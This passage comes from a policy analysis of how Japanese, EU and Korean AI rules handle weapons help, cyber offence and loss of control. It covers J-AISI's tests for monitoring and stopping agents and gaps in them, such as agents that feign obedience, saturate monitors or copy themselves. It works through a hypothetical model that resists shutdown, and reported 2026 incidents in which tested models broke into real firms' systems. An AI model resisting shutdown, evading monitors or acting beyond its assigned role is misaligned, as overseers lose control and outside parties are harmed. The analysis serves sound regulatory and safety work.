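The item on data could keep a model from learning dangerous techniques, so that it couldn't reveal them even if someone got around its refusals. But software defenders need much of the same information as attackers, so removing all of it would make the model less useful to defenders. Read literally, the item also applies to test data, which J-AISI presumably didn't intend, because the company needs dangerous test data to carry out the test in section 3.1.

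### Observing and controlling agents

Section 3.11, "observation and control" (観測と制御), is new in version 1.20 and applies only to AI agents. J-AISI defines observation as continuous monitoring to detect problems, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and control as having a way to stop or correct the agent once a problem is detected.

In the first half of the section, on autonomous behaviour, J-AISI describes agents that depart from the user's goals or are hostile towards the user. It also describes agents that put their task first and manipulate people's trust with persuasive answers, which can help them get around safeguards or gain privileges. J-AISI accepts that tests before release can't reveal everything an agent might do.

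Its test items have three layers. The company first checks its preventive measures, such as whether the agent has only the permissions it needs. Next, the company checks whether it can observe risky actions by the agent, including deleting files, raising its own privileges and running very large computations. The company should also be able to detect gradual drift from the original goal over a long task. Finally, it checks whether a person can step in and stop the agent when something goes wrong.

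These items match a good deal of the plain definition of loss of control.

| Part of the definition | What J-AISI suggests checking | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Can the company detect an agent drifting from its goal or the user's intent? | Does the agent behave differently when it recognises a test? |
| Correct | Does the company have a way to correct an agent after detecting a problem? | Does the agent resist correction or go back to its old behaviour? |
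| Shut down | Can a person stop the agent during a risky task? | Does the agent try to avoid being stopped? |
| Reliably | Does the stop function work in realistic tests? | How often must it work, and in how many trials? |

Most of the gaps arise because the items check whether the company has the right controls, but not how the agent would respond to them. J-AISI describes agents that evade safeguards, but none of its items involves testing an agent that has been given a reason to avoid shutdown. A stop button may therefore work in every test because the agent never had a reason to interfere with it.

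In the server agent example, J-AISI's measures would have helped before the escape. Strict permissions might have kept the agent from renting a machine, and monitoring might have revealed the copying. Once a copy was running elsewhere, the company's stop function might not have reached it. Section 3.11 suggests tracking how many agents are running, but the company could easily miss one on a computer it didn't know about.

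J-AISI judges an agent mainly against its user's goals, which works well if the user means no harm. But an agent that hacks into a hospital's systems on a criminal's instructions is still following its user's goal. Other items, such as those on harmful requests to outside systems, might cover the attack. An agent could also keep pursuing its user's goals after its developer has lost the ability to shut it down.

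In one item, J-AISI suggests that companies should be able to obtain and check an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. J-AISI adds in a footnote that some people think companies should not collect or store this text, for safety reasons. As a compromise, a company could encrypt the records and open them only when an agent has departed from its goal. That would help investigators afterwards, but nobody would be reading the text when the agent first planned to do something wrong.

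J-AISI also suggests two ways to check these controls. In verification, the company reviews the design and permission settings against a checklist. In validation, it runs the agent in a realistic environment, simulates attacks and tests whether people can stop it. J-AISI tells companies to assume that some problems will get past the preventive measures. That assumption is sensible, and it makes validation the more important check for loss of control.

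### Attacks on agents and attacks by agents

Section 3.6, on security, is mostly about protecting the AI system. It covers inputs designed to overload the system, confidential data with the wrong access settings, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text or images that the model reads. Only the item on harmful code addresses whether a company's own customers could use the system to attack others.

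The second half of section 3.11 covers an agent's interactions with the outside world, including the risk that the agent becomes a "stepping stone" (踏み台) for attacks on other systems. For example, an attacker might plant instructions on a web page that lead a company's purchasing agent to probe a supplier's network. The user didn't intend the attack and the agent didn't choose the target, so this is neither ordinary misuse by a customer nor an agent acting on its own initiative.

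J-AISI suggests checking that the agent can't send harmful requests to outside systems, that it has access only to the tools it needs, and that people can stop it if it misuses a tool. These measures would help no matter who was behind an attack. For agents that operate machines, companies should also make sure that the agent can't bypass physical safety devices.

An appendix to the guide goes further, listing "external attacks", in which an agent attacks services outside its own system, and "hostile behaviour", which can come from the agent's own reasoning as well as from an attacker. These categories describe what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 better than the second Basic Plan's wording on autonomous cyberattacks does, because they allow for attacks that nobody ordered.

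### Which systems and effects the guide covers

The guide covers systems built on large language models, including agents. Companies can also use parts of it for other systems, particularly those that work with images. A biology model that designs proteins without a language model is outside the main scope, even if it could help someone make a toxin. South Korea's safety duty could apply to such a model if it met the decree's conditions.

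J-AISI also says companies should focus on the system's direct effects on its users and on the networks, databases and services it connects to. For agents, companies should consider indirect effects too, where appropriate. J-AISI considers wider effects on society important but leaves them for later because experts are still debating how to evaluate them.

This limit is poorly suited to weapons risks. If a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to release a pathogen, the victims are neither users of the chatbot nor systems connected to it. Section 3.1 partly addresses this because one of its aims is to protect the lives and property of "other stakeholders" as well as users. But the company would be checking what the chatbot tells the terrorist, and the guide includes no method for estimating how many people could die.

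Cyberattacks and loss of control fit the scope better when they involve an agent. An agent that breaks into another firm's network directly affects an outside system, so the company should consider the break-in even if the agent's user suffers no harm.

The guide has no separate set of tests for frontier models. J-AISI instead sorts agents by how independently they act and what they can affect. There are three levels of independence, from assistants that follow instructions to agents that work without continuous supervision. There are also three levels of outside access:

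- looking up information
- changing things in the digital world, for example by running code
- operating physical equipment without a person in between

These levels help managers decide how strictly to oversee an agent. One that can only read a company's files needs less supervision than one that controls a factory. For loss of control, the levels may be a better guide than training compute, because a fairly weak model with access to a power grid can do more damage than a strong one with no tools. They are much less useful for weapons, since a simple chatbot with no outside access could still explain how to make a nerve agent.

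### From version 1.00 to version 1.20

J-AISI published the first version of the guide in September 2024. Version 1.10, dated 28 March 2025, added tests for systems that handle images as well as text. Version 1.20 added items on agents to several of the ten existing perspectives and introduced two new perspectives in section 3.11.

J-AISI's summary of the guide lists the item on harmful code among the 2025 additions. The item on CBRN and cyberattacks isn't among the additions it lists for either revision, so that item probably dates from the first version. If so, J-AISI has expanded its coverage of control over agents while leaving its weapons test largely unchanged.

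For the 2026 revision, J-AISI reviewed 34 documents and interviewed experts. The documents include the 2026 International AI Safety Report, material from the UK's AI institute and the US standards agency NIST, and several publications by OWASP, a software security group. J-AISI extracted more than 200 descriptions of risks from agents from these documents, sorted them into risks that arise in parts of the system and harms that result, and turned them into test items.

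The results are in Appendix A.3, which has 16 entries for risks in the system and 27 for harms. Several of them relate to loss of control:

- **Evading safeguards:** an agent gets around filters, permissions or monitoring, and may become uncontrollable.
- **Self-proliferation:** agents copy themselves until there are too many to control.
- **Seizing privileges:** an agent overwrites its permissions or impersonates a user who has more authority.
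- **Misalignment:** an agent's goals or values don't match what people intended.
- **Manipulating trust:** an agent pretends to be obedient in order to get around safety measures.
- **Saturated monitoring:** an agent sets off so many alerts that human supervisors can't keep up.

The entry on evading safeguards comes closest to naming loss of control, because it includes the phrase 制御不能な状態 ("an uncontrollable state"). The entry on trust covers deception by an AI system, which the Hiroshima list doesn't mention. The entry on saturated monitoring matters because section 3.11 relies so heavily on human intervention. If an agent asks for approval 500 times a day, its supervisor will probably start approving requests without reading them.

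Self-proliferation is closest to the self-replication in the Hiroshima Code, but J-AISI is concerned about agents multiplying to an uncontrollable number and using up resources. A single copy on an outside server might not fit that description, although it could be more dangerous than a hundred copies on the company's own machines. Section 3.11 includes no test of whether an agent can or would copy itself. J-AISI considered how broad each risk's effects were when deciding what belonged in the main text, which may explain why some risks appear only in the appendix.

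The appendix names forms of cyber offence but doesn't mention CBRN. Its entry on misuse gives phishing, malware, false information and deepfakes as examples. Weapons may be missing because the appendix is about what agents add to the risks of ordinary chatbots, and section 3.1 already covered weapons. But agents could add to weapons risks too, for example by ordering chemicals from several suppliers or running laboratory equipment. The appendix may also focus on computer systems because many of its sources are security publications.

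### Red teaming and self-assessment

J-AISI's evaluation guide describes red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, as a way to check resistance to malicious users. Testers develop detailed scenarios and try them on the real system. J-AISI refers readers to its separate guide to red teaming, from September 2024.

Red teaming of this kind suits weapons and cyberattack risks, since testers can try what a poisoner or hacker would try. It would also improve on the simple test in section 3.1, because testers can rephrase a request or spread it over many questions. It is less suited to loss of control, where there may be no malicious user to imitate.

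J-AISI expects companies to do most of this work themselves. It recommends repeating the evaluation during development, before release and while the system is in use, "within a reasonable scope" and at suitable times. Experts who did not work on the system can make the results more objective, but J-AISI describes outside evaluators as complementary. Signatories of the EU's Code, by contrast, must normally use qualified outside evaluators for their most capable models.

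The guide also sets no passing scores. For harmful output, J-AISI suggests measuring a score and checking that there is "no problem" with it, but lets each company decide what counts as a problem. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the CBRN item and make opposite decisions about release.

The second Basic Plan calls for J-AISI to evaluate frontier models itself. That work is separate from the guide, which is for companies, so a developer can't learn from the guide which results J-AISI would consider too dangerous.

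## One model's test results read under all three sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in the EU, South Korea and Japan. Its tests before release give three results:

- Of 100 novices who have only the internet, 12 write a plan for a biological weapon that experts judge workable. Of another 100 who also have the model, 31 do.
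- When a tester tells it to attack a practice network, the model finds software flaws and exploits them without further help.
- In 6 of 200 trials, the model interferes with an attempt to shut it down.

Assume that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, trained the model itself and used state-of-the-art methods. The developer sells to the public, so South Korea's defence exclusion doesn't apply, and nobody has been hurt. The training compute is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice South Korea's. South Korea's draft safety notice is only an indication of how the ministry interprets the Act.

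In the table, the last column shows whether the wording alone places the result under the clause.

| Test result | Rules | Clause that applies | Did the developer have to look? | Does the text settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a biological weapon | EU | Code, Appendix 1.4, CBRN entry | Yes | Yes, except for how much help is "significant" |
| Help with a biological weapon | South Korea | Article 32 and the decree's risk condition | Not for this hazard by name | No, but the result fits the condition easily |
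| Help with a biological weapon | Japan | Business guidelines, Part 3; J-AISI guide, section 3.1 | No, the guidance is voluntary | Yes, both texts name CBRN |
| Exploiting software flaws | EU | Code, Appendix 1.4, cyber offence entry | Yes | Mostly; "large-scale" leaves some doubt |
| Exploiting software flaws | South Korea | Article 32 and the decree's risk condition | Not for this hazard by name | No, it depends on what the model could attack |
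| Exploiting software flaws | Japan | Business guidelines, Part 3; J-AISI guide, section 3.6 | No, the guidance is voluntary | Yes, the guidelines name offensive cyber capabilities |
| Avoiding shutdown | EU | Code, Appendix 1.4, loss-of-control entry | Yes | Yes, except for what counts as "reliably" |
| Avoiding shutdown | South Korea | Article 32 and the decree's risk condition | Not for this hazard by name | No, and this is the most doubtful cell |
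| Avoiding shutdown | Japan | Business guidelines, Part 2; J-AISI guide, section 3.11 | No, the guidance is voluntary | Partly; the texts are about human control, not resistance to it |

### The EU cells

Signing the Code obliged the developer to look for all three problems before it had any evidence of them. The remaining doubts are about how serious the results are. The CBRN entry covers a model that "significantly" lowers barriers for malicious actors, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a rise from 12% to 31% is significant when the novices wrote plans but did no lab work. But the developer can't use that doubt to drop the hazard, and can only argue that the risk is acceptable.

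The word "enabling" in the cyber offence entry fits this result, even though the model needed no help, because a tester gave the order. A criminal customer could give the same order, and the model would then enable that customer's attack.

The developer would find it hard to defend a shutdown command that works 97% of the time as reliable for a widely used agent. If a company shut down 100 copies a day and each had an independent 3% chance of resisting, at least one would resist on about 95% of days.

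Without the signature, the developer would have to fit each result to the Act's general definition of systemic risk. This would be hardest for a model that resists shutdown but has caused no harm.

### The Korean cells depend on one another

Read strictly, the decree's condition requires a threat to life, bodily safety and basic rights together. The biological result meets the condition even on that reading, since an epidemic would threaten all three. The condition's circularity matters here because the developer knows of the threat only from a test that the Act doesn't mention.

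Once the biological result brings the model under Article 32, the developer has to identify and reduce "risks" in general, not just the one that triggered the duty. It would probably have to address the shutdown result too, because an agent that can break into networks and sometimes resists being stopped could hurt people.

The shutdown result alone is a much weaker reason to apply the duty. A model with no tools or dangerous knowledge might sometimes ignore a shutdown command and keep writing text. This threatens nobody's life, so the duty might not apply. Whether the Korean rules cover the behaviour can therefore depend on what else the model can do. That makes some sense, because a weak model that resists shutdown isn't very dangerous. But it also means a developer has no duty to look for the behaviour while the model is weak, when it would be safest to study.

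The cyber result falls between the two. The developer should expect the duty to apply if the practice network resembled a hospital's. If it resembled an online shop's, whether the duty applies depends on whether harm to property and privacy is enough to trigger it.

South Korea's safety institute could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a definition of each hazard, without waiting for lawmakers. A presentation by Korea AISI (2025) quotes Article 12 of the Act, under which the institute's tasks include defining and analysing AI safety risks and supporting the work that Article 32 requires. The definitions wouldn't bind companies, but they would make it harder for a company to call a missing weapons test an honest misunderstanding.

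### The Japanese cells

Japan's guidance names two of the hazards about as clearly as the EU's Code does, but no Japanese rule required the developer to run any of the tests.

A developer that did follow the guidance could still miss two of the results. J-AISI's item on CBRN checks what a system refuses to say, so it wouldn't reveal the rise from 12% to 31%. For agents, J-AISI suggests testing whether a person can step in and stop the system, but doesn't specify how many times to try. If a model resists 3% of the time, there is about a 74% chance that ten attempts to stop it will all succeed, in which case the developer will probably record that the stop function works.

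J-AISI's definition of security includes making sure that tampering doesn't cause an AI system to change its behaviour or stop unexpectedly. The developer therefore needs an agent that its operator can always switch off but an intruder can't. A developer could mistake a model's resistance to shutdown for good security, so it should check who gave the shutdown command as well as whether the model obeyed.

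### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers' models broke into real companies' systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed.

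Meta and Google had similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Unlike Claude, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment meant to be isolated.

The Claude models didn't have to break out to reach the internet, because an error in an outside evaluator's set-up had left them connected, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They were also running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. Anthropic distinguishes these cases from one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

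People disagree about how much to blame the models. In the presentation *AIに仕事を任せたら、勝手に会社の外へ出た*, Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at the Japanese firm Miyake, calls the incidents an accident in the design of human controls, not an AI "rebellion". Watanabe argues that the AI pursued a narrow goal people had given it, but in a way they did not expect and could not accept. Watanabe adds that telling a model not to go outside is different from making it technically unable to.

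In *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Paganini (2026) accepts that the set-up was faulty but criticises the models' reasoning. Anthropic's own assessment supports this criticism. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. However, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model stopped after realising during its run that it was somewhere unconnected with the exercise.

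Both accounts can be right, since a better set-up would have prevented the harm and a better model would have stopped sooner. The classification is the same under either account, because none of the texts requires the model to have rebelled.

**Under the EU's Code,** the incidents fit loss of control better than cyber offence. The cyber entry covers enabling large-scale attacks, but nobody wanted an attack on a real company, and the scale was modest, with Axios counting 15 affected systems in the most widespread of Anthropic's cases. The loss-of-control entry requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct" a model. A model probably meets that condition if it attacks real companies when its testers meant it to attack fictional ones.

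The best argument against this reading is that nobody tried and failed to redirect or stop the models. A company could say that it never lost control and merely gave instructions based on a false picture of the environment. That argument is reasonable for a model that had no sign of its mistake, much weaker for one that saw the signs and discounted them, and weakest for OpenAI's models, which got past a barrier meant to contain them. The European Commission has already called the OpenAI and Anthropic cases "loss-of-control incidents".

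The Code's term "lawlessness" also describes the behaviour well. It is one of the propensities the Code lists, and Samwald and colleagues define it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. A human tester who noticed that a target was a real company would have had to stop. However, lawlessness is only a possible source of risk in the Code, not a specified risk.

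Under the EU's Code, the incidents count as loss of control when the developer assesses its model and as cyberattacks when it reports to the AI Office. The duty to report serious incidents lasts for the model's whole life and covers a serious cybersecurity breach that the model led to directly or indirectly, whether or not anyone intended it. If a model had reached a real system and stopped before doing damage, the Code would probably treat this as a "near miss", which has no reporting deadline but can oblige the company to reassess its risks.

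**South Korea's Act** has neither category, so the ministry would have to ask whether the incidents involved a broad and serious risk to people. It could say yes, reasoning that models able to enter several companies' systems could also enter a hospital's. Under the draft notice, it would also have to find a "failure of the AI or something similar". A company could answer that the AI worked and the evaluator's set-up failed. The ministry could draw some support from Korea AISI's presentation, which groups loss of control with malfunctions such as bias and unreliability rather than with malicious use.

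BSA would probably want companies to handle such cases as ordinary security incidents. It argues that their existing cybersecurity programmes already cover many AI safety incidents, and that a separate procedure would add work without improving safety. Those programmes would be good at finding the connection error and warning the victims. But they were designed for attacks by people, and a team following them might fix the set-up and close the case without asking why the model ignored the signs.

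**In Japan,** the second Basic Plan covers the incidents only as cyberattacks, while the appendix to J-AISI's guide allows for both readings. Section 3.4 of the guide also suggests checking that an agent doesn't act beyond the role its developer defined. That check closely matches the incidents, since the models' role was to attack a practice target.

The same readings apply to the Meta and Google cases to the extent that their models also entered systems they hadn't been assigned. Unauthorised entry is enough to call the cases cyberattacks. Whether they were losses of control depends on what the models had been told and what they did when they saw evidence that the targets were real.

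The EU's Code and South Korea's draft notice both count their reporting deadlines from when the company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic learned in August of a break-in that had happened in January, so neither deadline would have started for about seven months. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. The Code partly deals with this by asking signatories to track relevant information before an incident happens, because they may otherwise lose or overwrite it.

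### The case for explicit lists

Legal scholars have argued for decades about a similar choice, between "rules" and "standards". The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is fixed in advance, while the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, has to be worked out later. South Korea's risk condition is a standard. The Code's list of hazards is closer to a rule, although it contains words such as "significantly" that someone still has to interpret.

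Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, but makes it easier for people to find out what the law requires and for courts to apply it. Rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. When situations are rare and varied, it takes less work to judge each one as it happens.

Each company training frontier AI has to assess the same hazards for every major model, and under a general clause each one has to work out for itself whether weapons and shutdown are included. This repeated work weakens the case for general clauses, which rests on how few companies train such models. Timing matters even more, because a regulator applying a standard often decides what the law required only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable in a case of careless driving, but it is a poor way for a developer to learn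 that it should have tested whether its model could help with biological weapons.

In this example, the EU's list required the developer to look for all three problems, but under South Korea's rules the developer could not be sure it had to look until it had found a serious problem.

A list also lets outsiders notice what a company has left out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares five companies' safety frameworks with the Code's four specified risks. Anyone can check where each framework deals with loss of control. A similar table for Article 32 would be much harder to make, because a company could list almost anything under "risks".

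Critics reply that a heading in a framework is not a good test, because a company can assess each listed risk shallowly and then stop looking. This is a real danger, since company frameworks tend to focus on familiar categories such as CBRN and cyber offence and include little on finding unfamiliar ones. But a general clause doesn't obviously make companies search more widely, and a broad reporting duty may make them search less, as BSA warned.

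### The case for general clauses

The main argument for a general clause is that lawmakers can't list a danger they haven't thought of. Japan's Basic Plan, for example, mentioned autonomous cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism only in its second version. A clause about threats to life and safety would have covered both from the start.

Listing specific risks can also narrow a law by accident. Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, naming some things implies excluding the rest. If South Korea added weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control to Article 32, a developer whose model caused another kind of disaster could argue that lawmakers had chosen not to cover it.

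A law can name a hazard but define it too narrowly, as California's frontier AI law does. According to BSA's summary, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 2026 break-ins would not qualify unless someone was hurt, so a company could lose control of a model in the ordinary sense without having to report it as loss of control. A general clause about harm to basic rights might cover those cases, because stolen credentials can violate privacy.

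John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules give more certainty when an activity is simple and stable, but that broad principles give more when it is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money. In the second case, well-advised companies search precise rules for gaps, and lawmakers close the gaps with more rules until nobody is sure what the whole requires. A company could try to exploit the phrase "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" by arguing that its model enables only attacks that are large or sophisticated but not both.

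Braithwaite thought binding principles backed by non-binding rules would work even better. The EU has something similar, with a general duty in the Act and the details in a voluntary code. South Korea has the binding principle, and its details are so far in a guideline and a draft.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied the debate to frontier AI. They recommended that governments start with high-level principles, supervise companies closely, quickly build regulators' expertise and move towards specific rules over time. They reasoned that the risks were poorly understood and changing, safety practices were immature, and developers were best placed to improve those practices. Anderljung later helped draft the Code's chapter on safety as a vice-chair.

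Their argument supports general clauses only where someone supervises companies closely. In South Korea, where fines are suspended and the safety institute depends on developers for access, companies have the freedom that general clauses allow without much of the supervision. The argument about poor understanding also applies less to hacking than to loss of control, because by late 2026 testers knew a good deal about measuring hacking skill but much less about measuring whether a model would resist its operators.

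Most of these objections, however, are about rules that set out what a company must do, and naming a hazard is a smaller step. The Code names loss of control but leaves the tests to "state-of-the-art" methods, so the list would not need to change if a better test appeared next year. To cover hazards that nobody foresaw, the Code also requires signatories to consider five broad types of harm as well as the specified risks, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their model evaluations. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to interpret the text by its purpose so that it stays "future-proof".

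These remedies are weaker than the list, because a company can put little effort into looking for unexpected behaviour and still report that it looked. But a general clause with no list has the same weakness for every hazard, including well-known ones.

South Korea's ministry could easily avoid excluding unlisted risks by accident. Its notice could define risk as harm to life, bodily safety or basic rights, "including" harm from help with CBRN weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control. The Code uses "including" in the same way, to set a minimum and leave room for other risks. This definition would still cover dangers nobody has thought of. The developer in the example would also know before testing that it had to look for all three of its problems, as long as the decree's conditions no longer let it decide in advance that its model was too safe to assess.
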